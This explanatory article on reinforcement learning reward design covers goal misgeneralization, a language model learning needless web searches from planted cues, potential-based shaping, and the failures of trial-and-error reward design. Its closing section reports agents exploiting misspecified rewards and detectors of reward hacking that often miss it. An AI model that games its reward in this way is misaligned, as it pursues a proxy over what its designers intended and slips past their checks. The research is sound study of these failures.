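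A designer can sometimes remove the weakness instead. Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that couldn't see distant worms but kept track of which corridors it had checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful agent with the best reward, so improving the agent's memory helped more than tuning its reward. Removing the weakness also avoids the search for the right bonus. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions for the box experiment, which is feasible only in a tiny simulation. Designers also need to recheck a bonus that makes up for a weakness whenever the agent improves, since the weakness may be gone.

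A designer who can carry out the intended strategy, by hand or with a script, can compare the total reward it earns in the training environment with the trained agent's total. If the intended strategy earns more, the agent has failed to find it, and better exploration, a better measure of distance or starting some episodes nearer the goal may help. If it earns less, the reward favours the wrong strategy, as with the circling bicycle. If the totals are equal, more exploration won't fix the problem, because the reward doesn't favour either strategy.

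### When two strategies earn the same in training

The standard example of such a tie is the video game CoinRun, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

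The reward was correct and the agent still played skilfully, but it had learned to move right instead of collecting coins. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one the reward defines. Both strategies earned a reward of 10 in every training level, so training longer on the same levels could not have distinguished between them.

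A success rate can hide this failure. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5% because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In those levels, running to the end without the coin earns nothing. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level still learned to collect them anywhere.

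An agent can also learn to pursue a subgoal that earns no reward. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward.

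It is hard to tell in advance which of two goals an agent will learn when training rewards both equally. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that they mostly followed shape instead. Each agent's choices were still consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often.

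Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. If the same holds outside toy mazes, removing a shaping reward late in training may not remove its influence on the agent's goals.

Training methods can look for levels in which strategies that otherwise earn the same reward earn different amounts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects environments by regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent earns. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores it there loses at most 0.01 per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct the mistake. But the regret in that one level can be as high as 10, so a method that selects for high regret will return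 to it. In grid worlds, such methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy required by the theory. They also can't help if the coin never moves in the designer's environment.

### Needless searches by a language model

Language models can learn the wrong reason for an action in the same way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with access to web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it used.

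In each training run, the researchers added one of three irrelevant cues to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. The cue was a made-up web index label, the word "reference" as a tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The model could then earn the same reward by searching on factual questions or by searching whenever it saw the cue. To find out which it had learned, the researchers gave it mathematics problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the mathematics problems used in training, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

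| Cue | Test problems | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | Increase (percentage points) | Increase after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Web index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 7.7 | 0.2 |
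| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 20.1 | 0.1 |

In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The needless searches sometimes had little effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, the web index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. With the answer tags, accuracy fell by 11.8 points.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding cues associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems. These cues caused no clear increase in needless Python calls on factual questions, probably because the model never learned the mathematics task well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If using a tool doesn't reliably bring more reward, the model doesn't form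 a strong habit that a cue could trigger.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put the programming cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on the mathematics problems had no meaningful effect on Python use. The shortcut therefore seems to need both a well-learned tool and a cue that fits it. But the evidence about skill comes from only two tools, one that the model learned and one that it didn't. A stronger test would train the model to use Python well and then check whether the programming cues began to affect its Python use.

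For the repair, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and every needless call cost 0.5:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × (number of needless calls)

This penalty is meant to change which strategy is best, since a correct answer with a needless search now earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty removed the effect almost completely, and accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved. However, a correct answer with three calls judged needless earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer with none, so a judge that often mistook useful calls for needless ones could teach the model to give up on hard questions.

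The published results for the repair cover only mathematics, where the model should never search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well. This is a real possibility, because the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem in training, so the model can't have learned directly from the penalty to ignore the cue there. The penalty may have made the model more selective or just less willing to search, and results on factual questions would show which.

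The experiment was also small and artificial. It used one model, invented cues, 30 training steps and a single run for each condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Real training data contains many weaker cues that nobody planted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly the answer tags were linked to questions that called for a search. When 80% of the training examples with the tags called for a search, the tags still raised needless searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the increase was zero. A designer who suspects a particular cue can therefore try mixing it into other kinds of question, much as Langosco and colleagues moved a few coins. A judge of individual tool calls costs more to run, but the designer doesn't have to guess the cue first.

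## When does shaping speed up learning, and by how much?

The theorem on potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it sooner. In controlled tests, some agents learned a task only with shaping, some learned at almost the same speed without it, and some did worse with it. How much shaping helps depends largely on how hard the task reward is to find by chance, though the learning algorithm's starting estimates can matter just as much.

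### Remaining distance as a potential

In 1999, Ng and colleagues tested their theorem in a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, with γ = 1. A move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Klassen explains how they chose the potential. An agent that heads for the goal gains about 0.8 squares per step, so they used

Φ(s) = −(squares to the goal) / 0.8

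This is close to the best possible return from each state. From 18 squares away, the trip takes about 22.5 steps, for a return of −22.5. With this shaping, a step toward the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and a step away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. Without shaping, both steps earn −1, and the agent learns the difference only after it has reached the goal.

Ng and colleagues also tried the potential at half strength, which badly underestimates the remaining penalty but still ranks the squares correctly. A step toward the goal then earns −0.375 and a step away −1.625. Agents learned faster with either potential than with none. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. One potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag, and it also sped up learning even though it gave no guidance between flags.

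These were easy cases for shaping. The grid had no walls, so distance was an almost perfect guide, and the designers could work out nearly the right potential by hand.

### How a rough estimate saves exploration

Without any guidance, even a careful explorer may have to visit every state at least once. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that a rough estimate of each state's value can remove much of that work. If V*(s) is the best possible return from state s and Ṽ(s) is the designer's estimate, the proof assumes that

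V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s) for every state

for some number β of at least 1. The estimate can be wrong everywhere, as long as multiplying it by β never leaves it below the truth.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze where the best possible return is 0.8. The estimate for the first square of the left-hand passage is 0.3. With β = 1.5, that square can be worth at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so turning left is a mistake, and the agent can ignore everything it can reach only through that square. With β = 3, the square could be worth up to 0.9, so the agent has to explore the passage to find out whether turning left is a mistake.

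The agent doesn't know the figure of 0.8 in advance. Its algorithm starts with optimistic estimates and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks with each try. The estimate for the correct turn stays at 0.8 or above (with high probability), while the ceiling pulls the estimate for the left turn toward 0.45. After enough tries the left turn looks worse and the agent stops taking it. The number of tries grows with

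(β × largest estimate / gap)²

where the gap is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. If the gap were twice as wide, the agent would need about a quarter as many tries.

The total return lost during learning then depends mainly on the number of states that the estimate can't rule out. The main term of the bound on this loss grows with the square root of the product of that number and the number of episodes. Halving the number of these states therefore halves the episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode down to a given level.

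Gupta and colleagues tested the method in small mazes. It helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimate ruled out the other half. It helped much less in a single corridor where all exploration leads the same way. Estimates with β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but a very large β slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal. Most of the benefit usually came from the ceiling on values, and using the estimate only to scale the exploration bonus helped less.

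These results concern a special algorithm that uses the designer's estimate both as a ceiling and to scale a bonus, so they don't directly cover the usual practice of adding a shaping reward to the task reward. The researchers also made their estimates by randomly distorting the true values, which an engineer with a new task couldn't do. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) points to the same assumption and studies how to learn the estimate instead.

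Devidze gives an example where the savings are far larger. The agent learns along a chain of states, with the goal at one end. With 20 states on the goal's side of the start and 20 on the other, the bounds on the experience it needs are:

| Reward | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | At least 1,048,575 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 840 |
| Task reward, novelty bonus and shaping | At most 42 |

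The novelty bonus makes the biggest difference in this example. The shaping reward comes from the agent's own successes, so it gives no guidance until the agent has reached the goal once. After that, it immediately shows which action is best in each state.

### A running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated humanoid with ten leg joints. The basic reward favoured matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised jerky movement and high torque. The researchers then added three terms, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs, and tested them in two forms. The ordinary form rewarded the posture itself at every step, while the potential-based form rewarded only changes in it.

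Jeon and colleagues trained ten policies with each reward. All three rewards led to similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, or about half an hour. The potential-based form learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher score on the basic reward, but they call the gain in speed marginal. A small gain makes sense because the basic reward was already dense. The robot received more reward at every step for moving closer to the right speed, so it never had to search for a first success.

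The shaping did make training more consistent. The variance in score between runs was 0.946 with the potential-based form, 1.905 with the ordinary form and 2.025 with no shaping. Without shaping, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training. They also often fell in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected the gait.

The two forms differed most clearly when the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Unlike the ordinary form, the potential-based form worked across most of that range. With the ordinary form, a heavy reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a runner naturally leans and sways. At ten times its tuned weight, that reward was worth up to 50 per step, while matching the commanded speed was worth at most 10. The potential-based version adds up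 to almost nothing over a steady run, whatever its weight.

The comparison somewhat favours the potential-based form. Its tuned weight for staying upright was 1, against 5 for the ordinary form, so a tenfold increase raised the weights to 10 and 50. The researchers also gave up the strict guarantee by dropping the discount factor from the shaping formula, because they found training unstable with it. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner still discounted at 0.99. This left the ordinary reward in place at 1% of its strength, so the robot could still earn a little by holding a posture.

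The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the ordinary form and 0.639 metres with the potential-based form. The ordinary form was therefore better if the designer wanted the robot to run at 0.6 metres. If that height was only a hint, the potential-based form was better, because the taller gait earned more of the basic reward.

### When a correct potential encourages the wrong step

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) showed that whether shaping helps can depend on the agent's initial Q-values (its estimates of future reward). In a 25-by-25 grid, the agent was given the best possible potential, the true optimal value of every state. When its Q-values started at 1 or −1, it still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took longer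 to settle. Starting with slightly pessimistic Q-values removed that delay.

After the agent first tries an action, its algorithm moves the estimate toward the reward plus γ times the starting value. The estimate rises, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action, only if

task reward + shaping reward > (1 − γ) × starting value

Suppose the route to the goal is 48 steps long, γ = 0.95, and the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. The agent is ten steps along, all its estimates are −1, and the task reward is 0 until the goal. The potential ranks the states correctly, but the first updates go wrong:

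| Step | Shaping reward | New target | Target after adding 1 to the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 0.95 × 11/48 − 10/48 = 0.009 | −0.941 | −0.991 |
| Away from the goal | 0.95 × 9/48 − 10/48 = −0.030 | −0.980 | −1.030 |

Both of the original targets are above −1, so if the agent happens to try the wrong step first, that step's estimate rises above those of the untried steps, and the agent repeats it. The shaping reward was negative, but not negative enough to lower the estimate.

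Adding 1 to the potential of every state except those that end the episode fixes this. The agent still prefers the same states, but each step that doesn't end the episode now earns 0.05 less, because 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05. The step toward the goal still raises its estimate, while the step away lowers it. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values explains the fix more simply, since starting the estimates at −1 with the potential raised by 1 is the same as starting them at 0 with the original potential.

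Even if it starts at 0, a potential that rises evenly along the route eventually discourages correct steps. After k steps, the next correct one earns (0.95 − 0.05k)/48, which is negative once k passes 19 because discounting then reduces the potential by more than the step adds. Müller and Kudenko therefore used a potential that grows exponentially, from 1 at the start to 32 at the goal. On this route, each correct step would multiply the potential by about 1.075. Since 0.95 × 1.075 is more than 1, every correct step would earn a positive shaping reward.

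They tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 in the grid. When the task reward came only at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting value. When the task reward was −1 per step, the matching constant gave mixed results. With a starting value of 0, the matching constant lowers every potential by 20. Because the potential has to return to zero when an episode ends, the agent then gets an extra reward of 20 for any ending, including running out of time. Some runs learned very quickly, and others kept going back to a place where time had run out before.

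The constant mattered for neural networks too. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1, the agent learned reliably only when the constant added 0 or 1 to the reward at each step, and 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced. Shaping helped there when the constant left the reward unchanged or lowered it, but with any constant that raised the reward, the agent scored near zero.

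Adding a constant to the potential doesn't fix every failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents that could see only a small part of the grid around them. In one task with a 5-by-5 view, some agents with an accurate distance potential got stuck in loops and never learned, and shifting the potential did not help. *RECREG* (2026) reports a similar problem with program-generated potentials. With one learning algorithm, these potentials made training slightly unstable and led to a worse policy. With another, the agent settled on the safest possible behaviour and earned nothing.

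### The agent's own estimates as a potential

In place of the unknown optimal values, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used the agent's current estimates of them as the potential:

Φ(s) = η × (current estimate of the value of s)

The number η (eta) sets the strength of the shaping. With η = 1 and γ = 1, a step from a state the agent values at 0.2 to one it values at 0.5 earns an extra 0.3. The potential changes whenever the estimates do. If all the estimates are still zero, the shaping reward is also zero, so this method can't lead an agent to its first reward.

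The researchers added the method to DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. They tested six shaping strengths on each game, with five runs per strength, and kept the best strength for each game. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where they more than doubled, and fell in six. The median score across the games rose from 45% to 60% of human level.

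Choosing the best of six strengths for each game overstates the gain a designer should expect, because with only five runs some settings will win by luck. The proof that learning converges covers only strengths η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The best overall setting was about 2, some 400 times higher.

Some of the gain may also come from a higher effective learning rate rather than from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for one simple learning rule, their method has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. With η = 2, the learning rate would triple. DQN uses a different rule, so the equivalence is only a rough guide there. The Atari experiments used the same learning rate for every η, so they don't show whether an unshaped agent with a higher rate would have done as well.

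### Sparse against dense rewards

An agent usually learns faster with a dense reward, but it doesn't always end up with a better policy. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a dense and a sparse reward for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. The dense reward graded the direction and size of each turn, while the sparse reward was −1 per step. Both gave 100 for reaching the target. Over five runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse one but reached the same performance by the end.

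In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, and a sparse reward produced a better policy than a dense one. The dense reward was minus the distance to the target at each step, or 1 per step inside the target, over episodes of 1,000 steps. The sparse reward was −1 per step until the fingertip came almost to rest on the target, which ended the episode.

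Across 30 runs with each reward, the arm learned faster with the dense reward. However, the final policies trained on the sparse reward reached the target faster than those trained on the dense reward, about three times as quickly when the target was large and twice as quickly when it was small. With the small target, they even scored higher on the dense reward than the policies trained on it.

A likely reason is that the dense reward gave the arm little incentive to arrive quickly. Taking 40 steps instead of 20 loses it only a few per cent of the reward available in 1,000 steps. Under the sparse reward, the same delay doubles the penalty. The two versions also ended their episodes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how often the arm receives a reward.

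Drone racing gives a sharper contrast. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained simulated drones to fly through gates on two tracks. The dense reward paid for each reduction in distance to the next gate. The sparse reward paid for passing gates and completing laps. Each policy then attempted 50 runs of three laps on its track:

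| Track | Lap time, dense | Runs completed, dense | Lap time, sparse | Runs completed, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | No laps | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | No laps | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

On open tracks, the dense reward produced faster drones. On tracks with obstacles, it trapped them because they had to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it. The distance reward trapped the agent in the same way in the maze with a dead end.

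Pasumarti and colleagues then trained two drones against each other with the sparse reward, giving a larger reward to whichever was ahead. The resulting policy won 91.17% of its simulated races on average. Against the drone trained alone on the dense reward, it won all 50 races on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Adding an opponent and an overtaking bonus to the dense reward often made the results worse.

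The "sparse" reward was only relatively sparse, because a drone still earned 5 or 10 at every gate and 50 for finishing a lap in the lead. The result is therefore better evidence for rewarding stages of the task, instead of every metre, than for rewarding only the win.

A designer can also use both kinds of reward in turn. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on a sparse reward first and a dense one later. The arm did about as well at first as one trained only on the dense reward, and then did better.

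### Where the gains appear

Shaping helps most when an agent can't reach the goal by chance. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, can learn a robot task with a dense reward but fail at the same task with a sparse one. *SLOPE* (2026) reports that, on tasks with sparse rewards, splitting the work into stages by hand and rewarding each one improved performance significantly. General bonuses for novelty or varied behaviour were enough only in the simpler tasks.

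An engineer can check whether a sparse reward is likely to work before writing any shaping reward. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps, and treated ten successes as enough. The count depends on the time limit for each attempt, because a short limit may end an attempt before the agent reaches the goal, while a long one may leave the agent stuck somewhere useless. With suitable limits, four real robots had little need for shaping, since they learned from camera images within two to three hours on a reward of −1 per step.

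How rarely an agent finds the reward may matter more than how late the reward arrives. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a simple mathematical model of an agent that moves toward a target and earns most of its reward for where it stops. If the agent's average stopping point starts a distance d from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size, the learning time grows roughly as

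e^(d²/2) / d²

Doubling d from 3 to 6 makes learning more than 100,000 times slower. Dividing the same journey into more steps hardly changes how long the agent takes to learn to hit the target, although it then needs a further, shorter phase to straighten its path. In this model, a shaping reward that gave partial credit for near misses would help enormously, while one that only delivered the same reward earlier would help little. But the model averages over so many episodes that random noise disappears. Real agents learn from a limited number of noisy episodes, so late rewards probably slow them more than they do in the model.

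*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* summarises an older analysis by Laud and DeJong that focuses more on timing. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. If shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment. Rewarding every step doesn't shorten the horizon if the rewards are misleading.

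Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured that difference in LavaCrossing, a grid where the agent has to get past lava to reach the goal. A potential based on the length of the true path raised the area under the learning curve, a measure of performance over all of training, by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with the sparse reward and with a potential based on straight-line distance. The straight-line potential gave no detectable gain over the sparse reward and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. With a bonus that was not potential-based, none of the 20 agents learned the task.

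## Why does trial and error fail to catch bad rewards?

Engineers usually design a reward by trial and error. They write a first version, train an agent on it, watch how it behaves, adjust the reward's terms or weights, and train again. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had designed their latest reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023).

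Trial and error catches blatant failures, such as an agent that rides a bicycle in circles. But each round tests a reward with one learning algorithm, at one level of skill, in the situations the designer happens to watch. A reward can pass every round and still favour the wrong behaviour under other conditions.

### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people from four US research universities design a reward. All had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and earned a bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

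The agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant designed the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the task exactly. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

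Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose optimal policy was worse at the task than the best possible policy. Most of these 16 rewards worked in the easy layouts, where food and water were in adjacent corners. Of all 30 rewards, 25 were correct in those layouts, but only 14 were correct with food and water in opposite corners. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents might never have seen the hardest case.

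One participant chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though their ranking of the four states looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning 10, then loses 9 on the walk back. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and only 39% of trips are this lucky. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty about a tenth of the time and earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

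Booth and colleagues trace most such errors to this habit of scoring how good each state is. In their study, 83% of participants described this approach, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant recognized the problem, warning that an agent would collect any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. That reward failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

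### Rewards that suit one learner

Participants tried about four rewards each and often kept editing after they had a correct one. Booth and colleagues later tested all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward kept an agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode during training, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one. This count is generous because a discarded reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms to be included.

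The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. To measure it on a larger scale, they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means the rankings agree on which of two rewards is better only about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 rewards written by participants, the correlation between the rankings from two different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, depending on the pair.

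Some of the disagreement was due to chance, since the researchers trained only ten agents per reward. But the most extreme reversals were real. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents given this reward spent an average of about 12,600 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,300 when it was 0.8.

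A designer who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several is therefore likely to favour that algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to tune for the learner. The first stays fixed as the standard for judging the agent. Their evidence comes from one tiny grid and mostly from students who had an hour. Professional engineers have more time, but they must choose far more than four numbers.

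### What a video doesn't show

Designers using trial and error watch the trained agent to spot a bad reward, but this works better for some tasks than for others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. For tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, the correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's score was 0.78. It fell to 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

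Video does not show everything that matters. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In other cases, the benchmark's score was flawed. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, yet the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two robots by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. There were only two raters, but they gave the humanoids the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings.

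### Checking the reward before training

A designer can also test a reward without training anything, by calculating what it would give for behaviours that people already know how to rank. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and proposed eight checks:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
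| Order of preference | The reward ranks one drive above another that people agree is better |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes in exchange for progress than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat a bad behaviour that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome |
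| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's results |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as the discount factor or what ends an episode |

The first five checks identify faults, and the last three give reasons to look more closely. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. For nine papers, Knox and colleagues had enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

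The third check asks how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose a car earns 100 for completing a 10-kilometre trip and −900 for a drive that ends in a crash halfway, while a parked car earns 0. If p is the probability of a safe trip, driving and parking are equally good when

100p − 900(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9

At that point the car completes nine trips, or 90 kilometres, for every drive that ends in a crash after 5 kilometres. The reward therefore favours driving over parking for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres per crash. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to change the −900 to about −10 million.

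None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on the researchers' rough estimate of that group's crash rate. The strictest would have allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as that group has. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. Trial and error can easily miss that a reward allows too many crashes, because a skilled agent may rarely crash under it. The problem matters when the agent has to choose between a dangerous trip and no trip.

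With heavier penalties, an inexperienced agent may learn that the safest choice is never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They also accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and when watching an agent changes the designer's idea of what the task requires. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error on the reward itself.

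*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) builds on the comparison of preferences with a single measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

### When the agent outgrows the test

Early tests usually involve small or briefly trained agents, which may not be able to exploit a flaw. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards in four simulations and trained agents with networks of different sizes. They also scored each agent on a "true reward" that represented what the designer wanted:

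| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
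| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars joining a highway from a side road, and the reward is the average speed of all cars. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops on the side road, the other 20 can travel at 30, and the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, but the waiting car never arrives. Smaller networks learned to merge and larger ones learned to stop, so a designer who tested only the smaller ones would have missed the flaw in the reward.

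Pan and colleagues found that the agent's reward and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, even after training, so a positive correlation in testing is weak reassurance. They tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* that their detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking that experts had labelled, but some of these detectors need a measure of the true objective, which a designer may not have.

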